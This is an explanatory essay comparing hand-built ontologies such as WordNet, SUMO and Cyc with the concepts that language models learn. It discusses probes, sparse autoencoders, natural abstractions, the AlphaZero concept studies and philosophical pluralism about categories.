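# Whether human-built ontologies match the concepts inside language models

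## Ontologies, model features, and what a match between them means

In computer science, an ontology is a written system of categories and the relations between them. A small one might list dog, mammal and animal, and record that every dog is a mammal and every mammal an animal. Researchers have built very large ones by hand, mostly so that software could look up meanings or reason from them. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn to predict text. During training they form internal patterns, which researchers call features. Some features seem to stand for familiar things, such as dogs or the past tense, although nobody gave the model a list of things to represent.

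Whether hand-built categories and learned features divide the world in the same places is mostly an empirical question. But the answer also depends on what "the same places" means, and people who report a match or a mismatch often have different tests in mind.

*Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal definition of an ontology as a pair (V, A). V is a vocabulary of concepts, such as dog(x), and relations, such as part-of(x, y). A is a set of logical assumptions that limit how the vocabulary can be interpreted. One of the simplest is "a dog is a kind of mammal", written in logic as "for every x, if dog(x) then mammal(x)". WordNet, SUMO and Cyc, three of the largest ontologies, differ a good deal in how much their builders put into A.

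### WordNet, SUMO and Cyc

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, led by George A. Miller, started WordNet in the mid-1980s as an aid for searching a dictionary by concept instead of by alphabet. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) presented the result as a lexical database for programs, since ordinary dictionaries had developed to suit human readers. WordNet is a lexical ontology, an ontology of word meanings. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. In the Open English Wordnet, a community-maintained successor, "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris" make up one synset. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. The noun "leaf", for example, can mean a plant organ, a sheet of paper or the hinged flap of a table.

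Pointers connect the synsets. For nouns, the most important pointer is the is-a relation, which links a narrower category to a broader one, such as sugar maple to maple, maple to tree and tree to plant. Other pointers link parts to wholes, or opposites such as wet and dry. The builders chose relations that apply widely across English and that users can understand without training in linguistics. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, 82,115 of them for nouns, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. Editors still decide what belongs in such a list, and the 2025 edition of the Open English Wordnet moved proper nouns to a separate resource.

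SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, dates from 2000, according to Pease and Benzmueller's *Ontology Archaeology*. In *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, Niles and Pease offered it as a starting document to a working group under the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, which wanted a standard set of general terms on which specialised ontologies could rest. SUMO merged existing work, and the credits in an early source file include several older upper ontologies, a set of axioms about time and a theory of holes. It focused first on upper-level categories, which are the most general in an ontology, such as object, process or quality. It has since expanded into specific subjects such as hotels, viruses and finance. According to the project's website, SUMO and its extensions contain about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms.

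Those axioms make SUMO a formal ontology, one whose categories have logical definitions. Allen (2020), in *Semantic Modeling with SUMO*, puts one of its rules into plain English. If something is a bakery, then there is some baking of food for humans that it does, and some commercial service by which it sells that food. A WordNet pointer cannot express anything so elaborate. SUMO also has a relation called disjoint, which holds between two classes when nothing is an instance of both:

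disjoint(C, D) implies that, for every x, not (C(x) and D(x))

WordNet has antonyms but no general way to record that two noun categories exclude each other. Its is-a links place dog and cat under a common ancestor but do not specify whether something could be both.

Cyc is older and much bigger. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began it in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argued that neither language-processing software nor machine learning could get far without a base of prior knowledge. For example, a program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." So his team set out to write a million axioms by hand. By 1995 they had about that many, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. The company behind Cyc now advertises more than 1.5 million concepts and 25 million explicit axioms. *Getting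 from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, puts the total labour at about 2,000 person-years.

Cyc's basic unit is the assertion, a statement in a logical language called CycL that holds by default and within a stated context. One pair of assertions in Lenat's article expresses the common-sense distinction between stuff and things. They say roughly that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

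The Cyc team's choices about where to attach assertions suggest that they wanted categories that let one rule replace many. In an example from *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, someone first notes that different horses do not share a leg. A software tool then helps the person move up the hierarchy to the more general rule that different physical objects do not share physical parts. They generalize no further because things in general can share plenty, such as an owner or a country of origin. "Physical object" is worth having as a category because so many rules hold at that level and fail above it. For living things, the team pointed Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added one rule, that two taxa are disjoint unless one falls under the other. For the 10,000 most common kinds of organism, that rule replaces about a hundred million separate statements.

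### The word "dog" in WordNet and SUMO

Wn, a Python library for reading wordnets, will list everything above a synset. For "dog" the main chain, in everyday wording where there is a choice, goes:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental mammal → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

Few people would say "chordate" or "whole" if asked what a dog is. The chain mixes terms from zoology, ordinary speech and abstract metaphysics. *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to another Python library, NLTK, lists two immediate parents for dog, canine and domestic animal, and the domestic-animal branch rejoins the main chain at animal. Canine groups animals by descent and domestic animal groups them by how they live with people, so dogs belong with wolves under the first parent but not the second.

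WordNet is linked to SUMO through a manual mapping finished in December 2002. In *Linking Lexicons and Ontologies*, Niles and Pease describe how they tied every synset in WordNet 1.6 to at least one SUMO class, using three kinds of link. The class may mean the same as the synset, it may be broader, or the synset may name a particular member of the class. On the dog chain, they give the SUMO counterparts of animal, organism and object, and all three are exact equivalents. Their other examples match less neatly, so these three alone would overstate how well the ontologies agree.

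| WordNet synset | SUMO class | Link |
|---|---|---|
| animal | Animal | same meaning |
| organism | Organism | same meaning |
| life ("living things collectively") | Organism | same meaning |
| object | Object | same meaning |
| Christian Science | ReligiousOrganization | class is broader |
| substitution | Removing, and also Putting | both classes are broader |
| Underground Railroad | Organization | a member of the class |

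WordNet separates organism and life because English does. Niles and Pease mapped both to one SUMO class because they saw the difference as linguistic, with no bearing on logic. WordNet defines Christian Science as a system of belief, but the mapping puts it under a kind of organisation. SUMO had no concept of space, so Niles and Pease mapped space to LengthMeasure, by analogy with how SUMO handled time. Words such as "best" and "stunt" depend on who is judging, and SUMO was supposed to hold only objective concepts, so they added a class for these words called SubjectiveAssessmentAttribute.

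An ontology's level of detail also matters. In early 2003 SUMO had about 1,000 terms and WordNet 1.6 had nearly 100,000 synsets, or around a hundred for each SUMO term. A word as specific as a breed name was therefore unlikely to have its own equivalent in SUMO. The current SUMO dictionary has an entry for the dachshund, which shows how much the level of detail depends on what later contributors happened to need.

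These differences don't make either ontology wrong. WordNet records distinctions found in English vocabulary, and SUMO's makers wanted classes precise enough for a machine to reason with. But the differences do mean that a language model has no single human ontology to match, so anyone reporting a match has to name the ontology used. Some mismatch is normal even between two carefully built human ontologies that one team tried to align.

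### Activations, probes, autoencoders and unembedding vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below. In a large model, the list has thousands of numbers. One can think of a list of n numbers as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with n dimensions.

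The individual numbers in h need not mean anything, so much research looks for features as directions in the space. If v is a direction that represents "animal", then the product h·v measures how far the activation points that way, and it should be high when the text is about an animal. The idea goes back to word vectors, the simpler lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to words. Keser and colleagues note that the step from "queen" to "king" in these vectors is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man". They cite a similar finding for image networks, in which the vectors for green and wood add up to a vector close to the one for tree.

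A probe is a small classifier that looks for a category somebody has chosen beforehand. The researcher collects texts, labels each as being about an animal or not, records the activations, and fits a formula such as

P(animal | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the output agrees with the labels. The fitted w is then a candidate direction for "animal". A probe of this kind has a lot of freedom. With n dimensions to work in, it can separate n + 1 typical points under any labelling whatever, sensible or random, so only its accuracy on fresh examples counts for much.

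A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few units drawn from a large learned set. In its basic form it has m units, usually many more than n, and unit i fires with strength

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Each unit also has an output direction dᵢ of fixed length. The SAE rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and training picks all the vectors so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

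‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each unit's activation and so pushes most units to zero on any given token. The length of dᵢ is fixed because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest units. In either case, a person or another model names each unit afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires. The procedure uses no labels, but it is not neutral, since someone chooses m and λ, and it assumes that a few units at a time are enough.

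A language model has one unembedding vector, u_t, for each token t in its vocabulary. At its output, the model scores each token as a candidate for the next one by computing u_t·h, where h is its final activation, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each vector belongs to a token, a researcher can match the vectors fairly directly to a lexical ontology. The common word "dog", for example, has its own vector. The match is imperfect higher in the ontology, where WordNet has categories such as "placental mammal" that take several tokens to write and so have no single vector.

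### Joints

The phrase "carving nature at its joints" comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates describes the skill of collecting scattered things under one idea and, at 265e, the skill of dividing an idea along its natural joints without hacking through the parts like a clumsy butcher. Philosophers use the image for the view that some classifications follow the structure of the world while others are arbitrary. Gold is a typical example of a natural category because what a chemist learns from one sample carries over to the next, unlike with "things that weigh less than a kilogram". Lenat used the same verb when he wrote of categories "with which to carve up the world", and Cyc's preference for the level at which many rules hold applies the same standard in practice.

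For a model, a joint can be something more modest, a division that the model uses in its own computation. Later layers treat inputs on one side of the division alike and inputs on the other side differently, and the difference shows in the output. The division between singular and plural nouns in English is a plausible example, because a model has to handle them differently to predict "is" or "are" correctly. Whether a word has an even number of letters is a less plausible example. A probe might read that property from the activations, but in most text nothing the model does later would depend on it.

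The distinctions a model relies on need not match those in nature. Keser and colleagues illustrate this with an image network that has to organise frog, cat, dog and horse. It could separate the mammals from the amphibian, or it could sort the animals by the backgrounds they are usually photographed against. If the network's answers depend on background, then it divides the animals by background, even if a zoologist would not.

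### Four tests of a match

A category is decodable if a probe can identify it from the activations of examples outside the probe's training set. This is the easiest test to run, and it suits ontologies because they supply the labels. For example, the positive cases can be everything below "animal" in WordNet, and the negative cases a mix of other nouns. Passing the test shows that the activations contain information about the category, but not that the model uses the category. If an activation merely identifies each word, a flexible enough probe could still recover many groupings of those words, including some the model never uses.

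A category is used if changing its feature changes the model's output in the expected way. This test comes closest to the idea of a joint. The researcher alters the activation h during the computation, for instance by removing its component along the feature's direction v. If v has length 1, that means replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The change in output has to be the expected one because almost any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes. The researcher uses the ontology to predict which effects should appear. If v stands for "mammal", removing it should weaken predictions about fur and milk while leaving grammar and spelling alone.

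A method that uses no labels may also recover the category. The researcher trains an SAE, or groups the activations into clusters, and only then checks whether any unit or cluster matches the category. The fit is measured by how often the category is present when the unit fires, and how often the unit fires when the category is present. A good score is impressive because the method wasn't given the category, but a poor score is harder to interpret. An SAE with more units may replace a single dog unit with several narrower ones (feature splitting), or its animal unit may not fire on dogs because a dog unit fires instead (feature absorption). Some methods are only partly free of labels. Keser and colleagues supply the bottom-level concepts, use clustering to find the groups above them, and take the names of those groups from an existing bank of concepts. Their procedure can therefore recover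 a hierarchy, but not the choice of concepts at its bottom level.

Coverage is the extent to which an ontology includes what the model represents. To measure it, a researcher goes through the model's features and looks for a counterpart to each in the ontology. Nobody has a complete inventory of a large model's features, so researchers have to use SAE units instead, which leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It is also unclear what should count as a counterpart. Cyc can express liquid nitrogen as LiquidForm(nitrogen) without having a separate term for it, which is one reason Lenat called the precise number of concepts a red herring. If every such combination counts, an expressive ontology can cover nearly anything, including features its builders never thought of, but if only ready-made terms count, many ordinary features will have no counterpart.

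Tests for decodability and use start with a category in the ontology and check whether the model has it, whereas a test for coverage starts with a feature in the model and checks whether the ontology has it. Recovery without labels combines the two, because the search starts from the model but the scoring starts from a category someone picked. The direction matters because a good result in one direction doesn't guarantee a good result in the other. Suppose an ontology has 100 categories, a model has 10,000 features, and each category corresponds to a different feature. All 100 categories could be decodable and used, but the ontology would still cover only 1% of the model's features. Conversely, if a very small model has 50 features and WordNet has a synset for each, coverage is complete, but a probe for almost any other synset may find nothing.

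Tests that run in the same direction can also give different results. A probe may detect a category that the model doesn't use. A category may also affect the output without matching any single SAE unit, because the model spreads it over several directions or the SAE splits it among several units. So saying only that a model "has" the concept of an animal leaves out the most useful information, which is the test it passed.

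## Three views of whether models divide the world as people do

Researchers and philosophers have given three broad answers. One is that models and people share many categories, because both learn about the same world or because models learn from what people write. Another is that models form categories of their own, including some that no human language has a word for. A third is that no single division is correct, because the best way to sort things depends on the purpose. These answers can be compatible, since a person could reasonably accept one for trees and another for justice.

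### Shared joints

The most developed argument for shared categories is the natural abstraction hypothesis of the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) begins with the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information that matters "far away" in space, in time or along a causal chain fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A litre of air, for example, contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it will lift a balloon needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure.

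The hypothesis also claims that these small summaries are the objects and categories people ordinarily think with, and that a wide range of other minds would learn roughly the same ones. In slides on the subject, Wentworth notes that small summaries must suffice fairly often, or science could not work the way it does. That supports the claim about physical systems, but it gives less support to the claim about other minds, because a system could have several good summaries and two minds could settle on different ones.

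Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this can't happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants to be sure that hers can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell show that her latent Λ must meet two conditions. The first is mediation:

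P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

This means that once Alice knows Λ, neither observation tells her anything more about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after one observation, and ε is a small number, or zero in the exact case. Alice must therefore be able to recover Λ from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no information about the state of the other.

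Bob's latent also has to satisfy mediation, so it carries everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's latent can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent has to be recoverable from any latent Bob might pick, it has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

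A coin example shows which variables get this guarantee. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is close to fair, both batches will have the same majority outcome, heads or tails. Any latent that explains why the batches resemble each other must therefore encode the majority outcome, at least approximately. It need not encode the exact bias, because nobody can recover that from 1,000 flips.

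The theorem gives "joint" a precise meaning, but its guarantee is limited. It applies only if the agents already make the same predictions and split the world into observations in the same way. A natural latent also may not exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and the two observations are otherwise unrelated. Even then, the theorem shows only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's. Among the tests for a match, this is closest to decodability, though the function could be too complicated for a simple probe. Bob could meet this condition by storing X₁ unprocessed, without doing anything one would call forming a concept.

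A second argument applies to language models and doesn't depend on physics. They learn from text by people who already use human categories, and predicting that text well requires keeping track of the distinctions that guided the writers. One commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made this point about pictures with English captions. A system that has to predict both the picture and the caption would do better if it learned the abstractions of English. This argument covers categories that the natural abstraction hypothesis might not. Another commenter expected "tree" to be natural but had doubts about "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their particular evolutionary history. A language model could still learn "justice" from text, as it could learn conventions such as "Monday" and "offside".

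The two arguments make different predictions about systems that learn without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so copying from people can't explain them. But the evidence comes largely from probes, so it concerns what can be decoded from the activations. Chess is also a small domain with fixed rules, and any player who wants to win has reason to consider king safety.

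Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have encouraged the same view. After Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on Claude Sonnet and GPT-4, a participant in an online discussion described the results as "a more abstract version of WordNet". The example was a Golden Gate Bridge unit linked to Alcatraz, San Francisco, bridges and tourist destinations. The comparison is loose, because only the links to bridges and tourist destinations resemble the is-a relations in WordNet's hierarchy. The links to Alcatraz and San Francisco are associations, which that hierarchy leaves out. A researcher who had worked on the GPT-4 autoencoders replied that most SAE units were harder to explain than they looked. A good label has to predict both when a unit activates and when it doesn't. One neuron in the older model GPT-2 seemed to respond to "stop", but it responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop" and not to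 most uses of the word.

If people and models divide the world in the same places, then categories that track stable regularities should be decodable from models and used by them, emerge without labels, and recur in models of different designs. Arbitrary groupings should meet none of these conditions, and WordNet categories should vary in how well they meet them. "Dog" and "animal" are good candidates on either argument, but "whole", which WordNet places between living thing and object, is a poor one because few writers sort things that way.

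### Joints of a model's own

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite premise. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M, each with members that the other lacks. Even within the overlap, they expect close inspection to reveal differences. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine. Researchers like finding human concepts in networks, and the familiar word makes it easy for them to assume that the neuron responds to everything a person would call sentiment and to nothing else.

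They propose to deal with the gap by coining words. Some would carry human concepts into a model, and others would let people refer to a concept of the model's. A useful new word would need to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. To coin one, Hewitt and colleagues add a token w to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding E_w, the vector by which the model reads the token in. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the new word, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. They choose E_w to minimise the average of a loss

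L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

which is low when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

They tried this on Gemma, a small open model from Google. One new word stood for obeying a length requirement. With the ordinary word "ensure" in the prompt, Gemma never produced a response as long as the tests required, but with the new word it often did. Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so it has only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target within 100 tries. Uniform guessing would have a 69% chance within ten tries. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses spread out and its chances rose sharply.

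The remaining experiment tried to convey a machine concept to humans. Gemma scored its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to capture the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, and refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was "extremely not" it. On a five-point scale, Gemma gave the two kinds of response average scores of 3.8 and 3.2, respectively.

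These experiments show that a new word can steer a model, but they don't test the premise, which Hewitt and colleagues explicitly assume. Two of the three words express human concepts, and the third expresses a preference that plain English describes fairly well, as a liking for rich, enthusiastic prose and a dislike of refusals. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any machine concept, but argue that without the word "house", people would struggle to talk about houses and could not form "houseboat". Having a word is a real advantage, but it concerns convenience more than what people can understand. The same issue affects Cyc, whose coverage depends on whether combinations of terms count.

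They also argue against the idea that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts. They say the gap may have narrowed while models were catching up with people, but should widen again once models can do things people can't. Their main example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players and helped AlphaGo win the game.

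The best direct evidence for concepts of this kind comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it had searched and rated lower. For each comparison, they looked, without using human labels, for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v·h (where h is again the activation) was higher at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the worse ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

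Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in several steps:

- They used only positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength, so the concepts had probably emerged late in training.
- They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and had to improve on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
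- They tested for novelty by checking whether each direction was easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty filter is the weakest step. It compares positions that occurred in games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play would count as new. The directions also came from AlphaZero's own games, which biases the comparison in favor of those games.

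Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each worked through positions for three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody ever named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
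| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster played the natural bishop move to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked a pawn move from Black, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

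Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, although people at their level do that anyway. Schut and colleagues also admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

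If the AlphaZero result holds up, it suggests that a model can have a usable concept that no human ontology lists. But the grandmasters apparently learned these concepts from about four examples each, so the concepts can't have been very alien. A defender of natural abstractions could say that AlphaZero found natural abstractions that people hadn't needed yet. Wentworth allows for this in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, noting that a tribe on an equatorial island would have no use for the concept of snow.

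Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues claim a more serious divergence in another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. In early layers the best probes were about 80–85% accurate, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had fallen to 50–65%. They conclude that the model's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning.

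The decline might instead reflect what each layer does. Early layers are close to the raw board, so a probe there may be detecting where the pawns stand. Late layers have to produce a move and can lose information that is no longer needed. The study also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, to see whether the concepts survived without memorised openings. Its abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The researchers also trained probes on Chess960 alone, but with 240 positions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of its training data, so low accuracy on new positions is hard to interpret.

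A thought experiment from forum discussions of SAEs shows how a model could divide the world in its own way while appearing to use human categories. In it, a network draws whatever animal the user requests. Its first 30 layers reduce the request to 50 numbers, for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next 30 layers turn those numbers into a picture using only geometry, with no variable for "giraffe" at any step. An SAE is then trained on these later layers, using requests for many different animals. Each request produces a characteristic combination of the 50 numbers, and the SAE is rewarded for describing each activation with as few units as possible. It will probably learn a giraffe unit and an elephant unit. With more units available, it might add one for fat giraffes.

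The SAE has found a real pattern, since giraffe requests do cluster. But the cluster comes from the mix of requests and doesn't reflect how the network draws. Someone could set the 50 numbers by hand to suit a unicorn and get a picture of one, even if the training data contained no unicorns. A list of animal units doesn't show that this is possible.

The example also shows that an intervention can mislead. Adding the giraffe direction to the activation would produce a giraffe because that direction combines the right furriness, size and tail, so "giraffe" would pass a simple version of the test for use. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher needs a case where they predict different results, such as changing only the tail or combining properties that no known animal has together.

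One reply is that language models are quite different from the drawing network, which does one task and can do it with 50 numbers. A language model handles an enormous number of tasks, but only a few at a time. It doesn't need to track an animal's height, a Latin verb's mood and the state of a computer program in the same sentence. An SAE with limited units to cover all of these might do better to use 50 for animal properties than 1,000 for individual animals. These differences make the SAE's assumption of sparsity more reasonable, but they don't guarantee that the SAE divides any particular task the way the model does.

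If models divide the world differently from people, methods that don't use human labels should find many stable units that affect the output but that people can't describe briefly. Probes for human categories should often be partly accurate, with systematic errors. The mismatch between human and model categories should also be larger in areas where models outperform people.

### No privileged division

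Both views so far assume that there is a fact about where the divisions lie. Some philosophers have doubted this, though they were writing about language and biology, not neural networks. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Each reading fits everything the speaker does if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine concluded that it makes no sense to say what a theory's objects are in absolute terms, only how to interpret that theory in another.

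Wentworth and Lorell start from the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal structures. For example, one model might use a hidden variable, the room's temperature, to explain why two thermometers in a room agree, while another might just predict the second reading from the first. Wentworth and Lorell think such differences are less common in practice than they could be in principle. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do if they had to weigh every possible meaning. Most meanings must already be ruled out before the baby hears the word. That is a good reason to think that people share a short list of possible meanings, but it doesn't show that a machine would have the same list.

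John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, thinks that categories can be real and that there are a great many of them, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the same family as lilies because of their structure and descent, while cooks sort the same plants by flavour. Both groupings pick out real similarities, and neither is a less accurate version of the other. WordNet similarly gives "dog" two parents, canine and domestic animal. On this view, someone who finds that a model's features match the zoological branch better has learned something about the model's training or its task, but not that zoology is the true classification.

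The discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* includes human examples that support the same view. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island, besides the ones they are sailing between, and following how it moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators found the anthropologists' bird's-eye maps just as hard to follow. Both groups had the same kind of brain and were dealing with the same sea, but they used different tools. Legal categories can also change with technology. American law once gave landowners control of all the space above their property, but it changed after aeroplanes made that definition inconvenient.

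One participant distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that small summaries are good enough for many predictions, from the stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one natural set of summaries, so a person and a machine would arrive at the same one. The participant accepted the first and rejected the second, citing competing schools in science. Replying to a different comment in the thread, Wentworth argued that minds can differ in which natural abstractions they use, but that the possible ones are discrete. In his view, one person may distinguish more kinds of snow than another, but they won't have intuitive concepts of snow that are almost identical yet different. If so, pluralism is limited to choosing from a fixed set of concepts. Dupré's lilies and onions are compatible with that, but the change in property law looks more like a boundary that people moved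 to where it suited them.

There is also a version of pluralism about the inside of a single model. Suppose a language model stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activations, where the 50 dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. One can then write that part of the activation in two ways:

h = a₁v₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀ or h = b₁w₁ + … + b₅₀w₅₀

Each v is the direction for an animal, and each w is the direction for an attribute. Both sums fully describe the same activation. Suppose one part of the model stores facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction, while another part reads the furriness direction to infer that a furry animal could trouble someone with allergies. If a researcher describes everything in terms of animals, the elephant facts will be easy to follow, but the allergy rule will look like up to a thousand small connections, one for each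 animal. Using attributes instead makes the allergy rule simple but the elephant facts complicated.

Adding the two sums doesn't fix this, because each already equals the whole activation. One could halve every coefficient before adding, but then the coefficients would no longer match the values that either part of the model reads. One could also object that the attributes must be the basic units, since an elephant in this model is only a bundle of them. But the model attaches facts to this particular bundle, which sets it apart, and this would be hard to notice in a description that used only attributes.

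Nobody has shown that large language models are organised this way. If they are, researchers have to ask separately, for each piece of computation, which categories a model uses. An ontology such as SUMO, which has separate classes for objects and their attributes, might match one part of a model through its objects and another through its attributes. If no division is privileged, the result of a comparison should depend heavily on the layer, the task and the method, and several different ontologies should fit about equally well.

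### Where the views make different predictions

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions that researchers can investigate, though no view is precise enough for one experiment to refute it.

| Question | Shared joints | Joints of a model's own | No privileged division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an ontology's structure appear in the geometry of word vectors? | Yes, and more clearly than a made-up ontology's | Partly | Yes, for several ontologies at once |
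| Do models use the categories that probes can read? | Usually | Often not | It depends on the task |
| What do methods without labels find? | Mostly familiar categories | Many units that people have no word for | Different units under different settings |
| Do models converge? | Yes, with each other and with people | Perhaps with each other, but less with people | Only where data and tasks are similar |

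Park and colleagues report that WordNet's hierarchy is visible in the geometry of language models' unembedding vectors, as one would expect if models divide the world as people do. But this finding supports that view only if an arbitrary hierarchy over the same words would not produce the same pattern. Even then, the vectors might reflect which words appear together in text without the model using the concepts "mammal" or "animal" for anything.

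Whether models use the categories that can be decoded from them matters most to the disagreement between the view that models divide the world as people do and the view that they divide it in their own way. If removing the direction for a human category regularly has the effects that the ontology predicts, and no others, it becomes hard to maintain that the model works with something else. The drawing network illustrates why the test should use interventions for which the two views predict different results.

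Methods that don't rely on human labels have so far produced evidence for both sides. An early example, *Asking without Telling* (2020), examined the language models BERT and ELMo using a classifier that had to make a yes-or-no decision by first sorting its inputs into subclasses that were not specified in advance. Some of the subclasses matched existing categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a split between large and small numbers, had no counterpart in the standard labels. But people also distinguish large numbers from small ones, so this mismatch shows that one set of categories was incomplete, not that the models' concepts are alien.

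Such findings are more convincing if a different method would find the same units, but other work indicates that SAEs don't produce one canonical set. A useful control is to run the same method on a network with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so any familiar-looking units must come from the data.

Researchers can also search for a concept by its relations to other concepts, without labelled examples. Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, built a general framework for this around an existing method for finding truth in language models. That method looks for a feature whose values for a statement and its negation add up to one, with one of the two values close to one. The feature it found correlated fairly well with whether statements were true. An ontology could supply similar relations. For example, every dog is a mammal and no dog is a cat, so a researcher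 could look for three features where the first never fires without the second and never fires with the third. Hänni warns that a contrived set of features may satisfy the relations just as well as the intended set.
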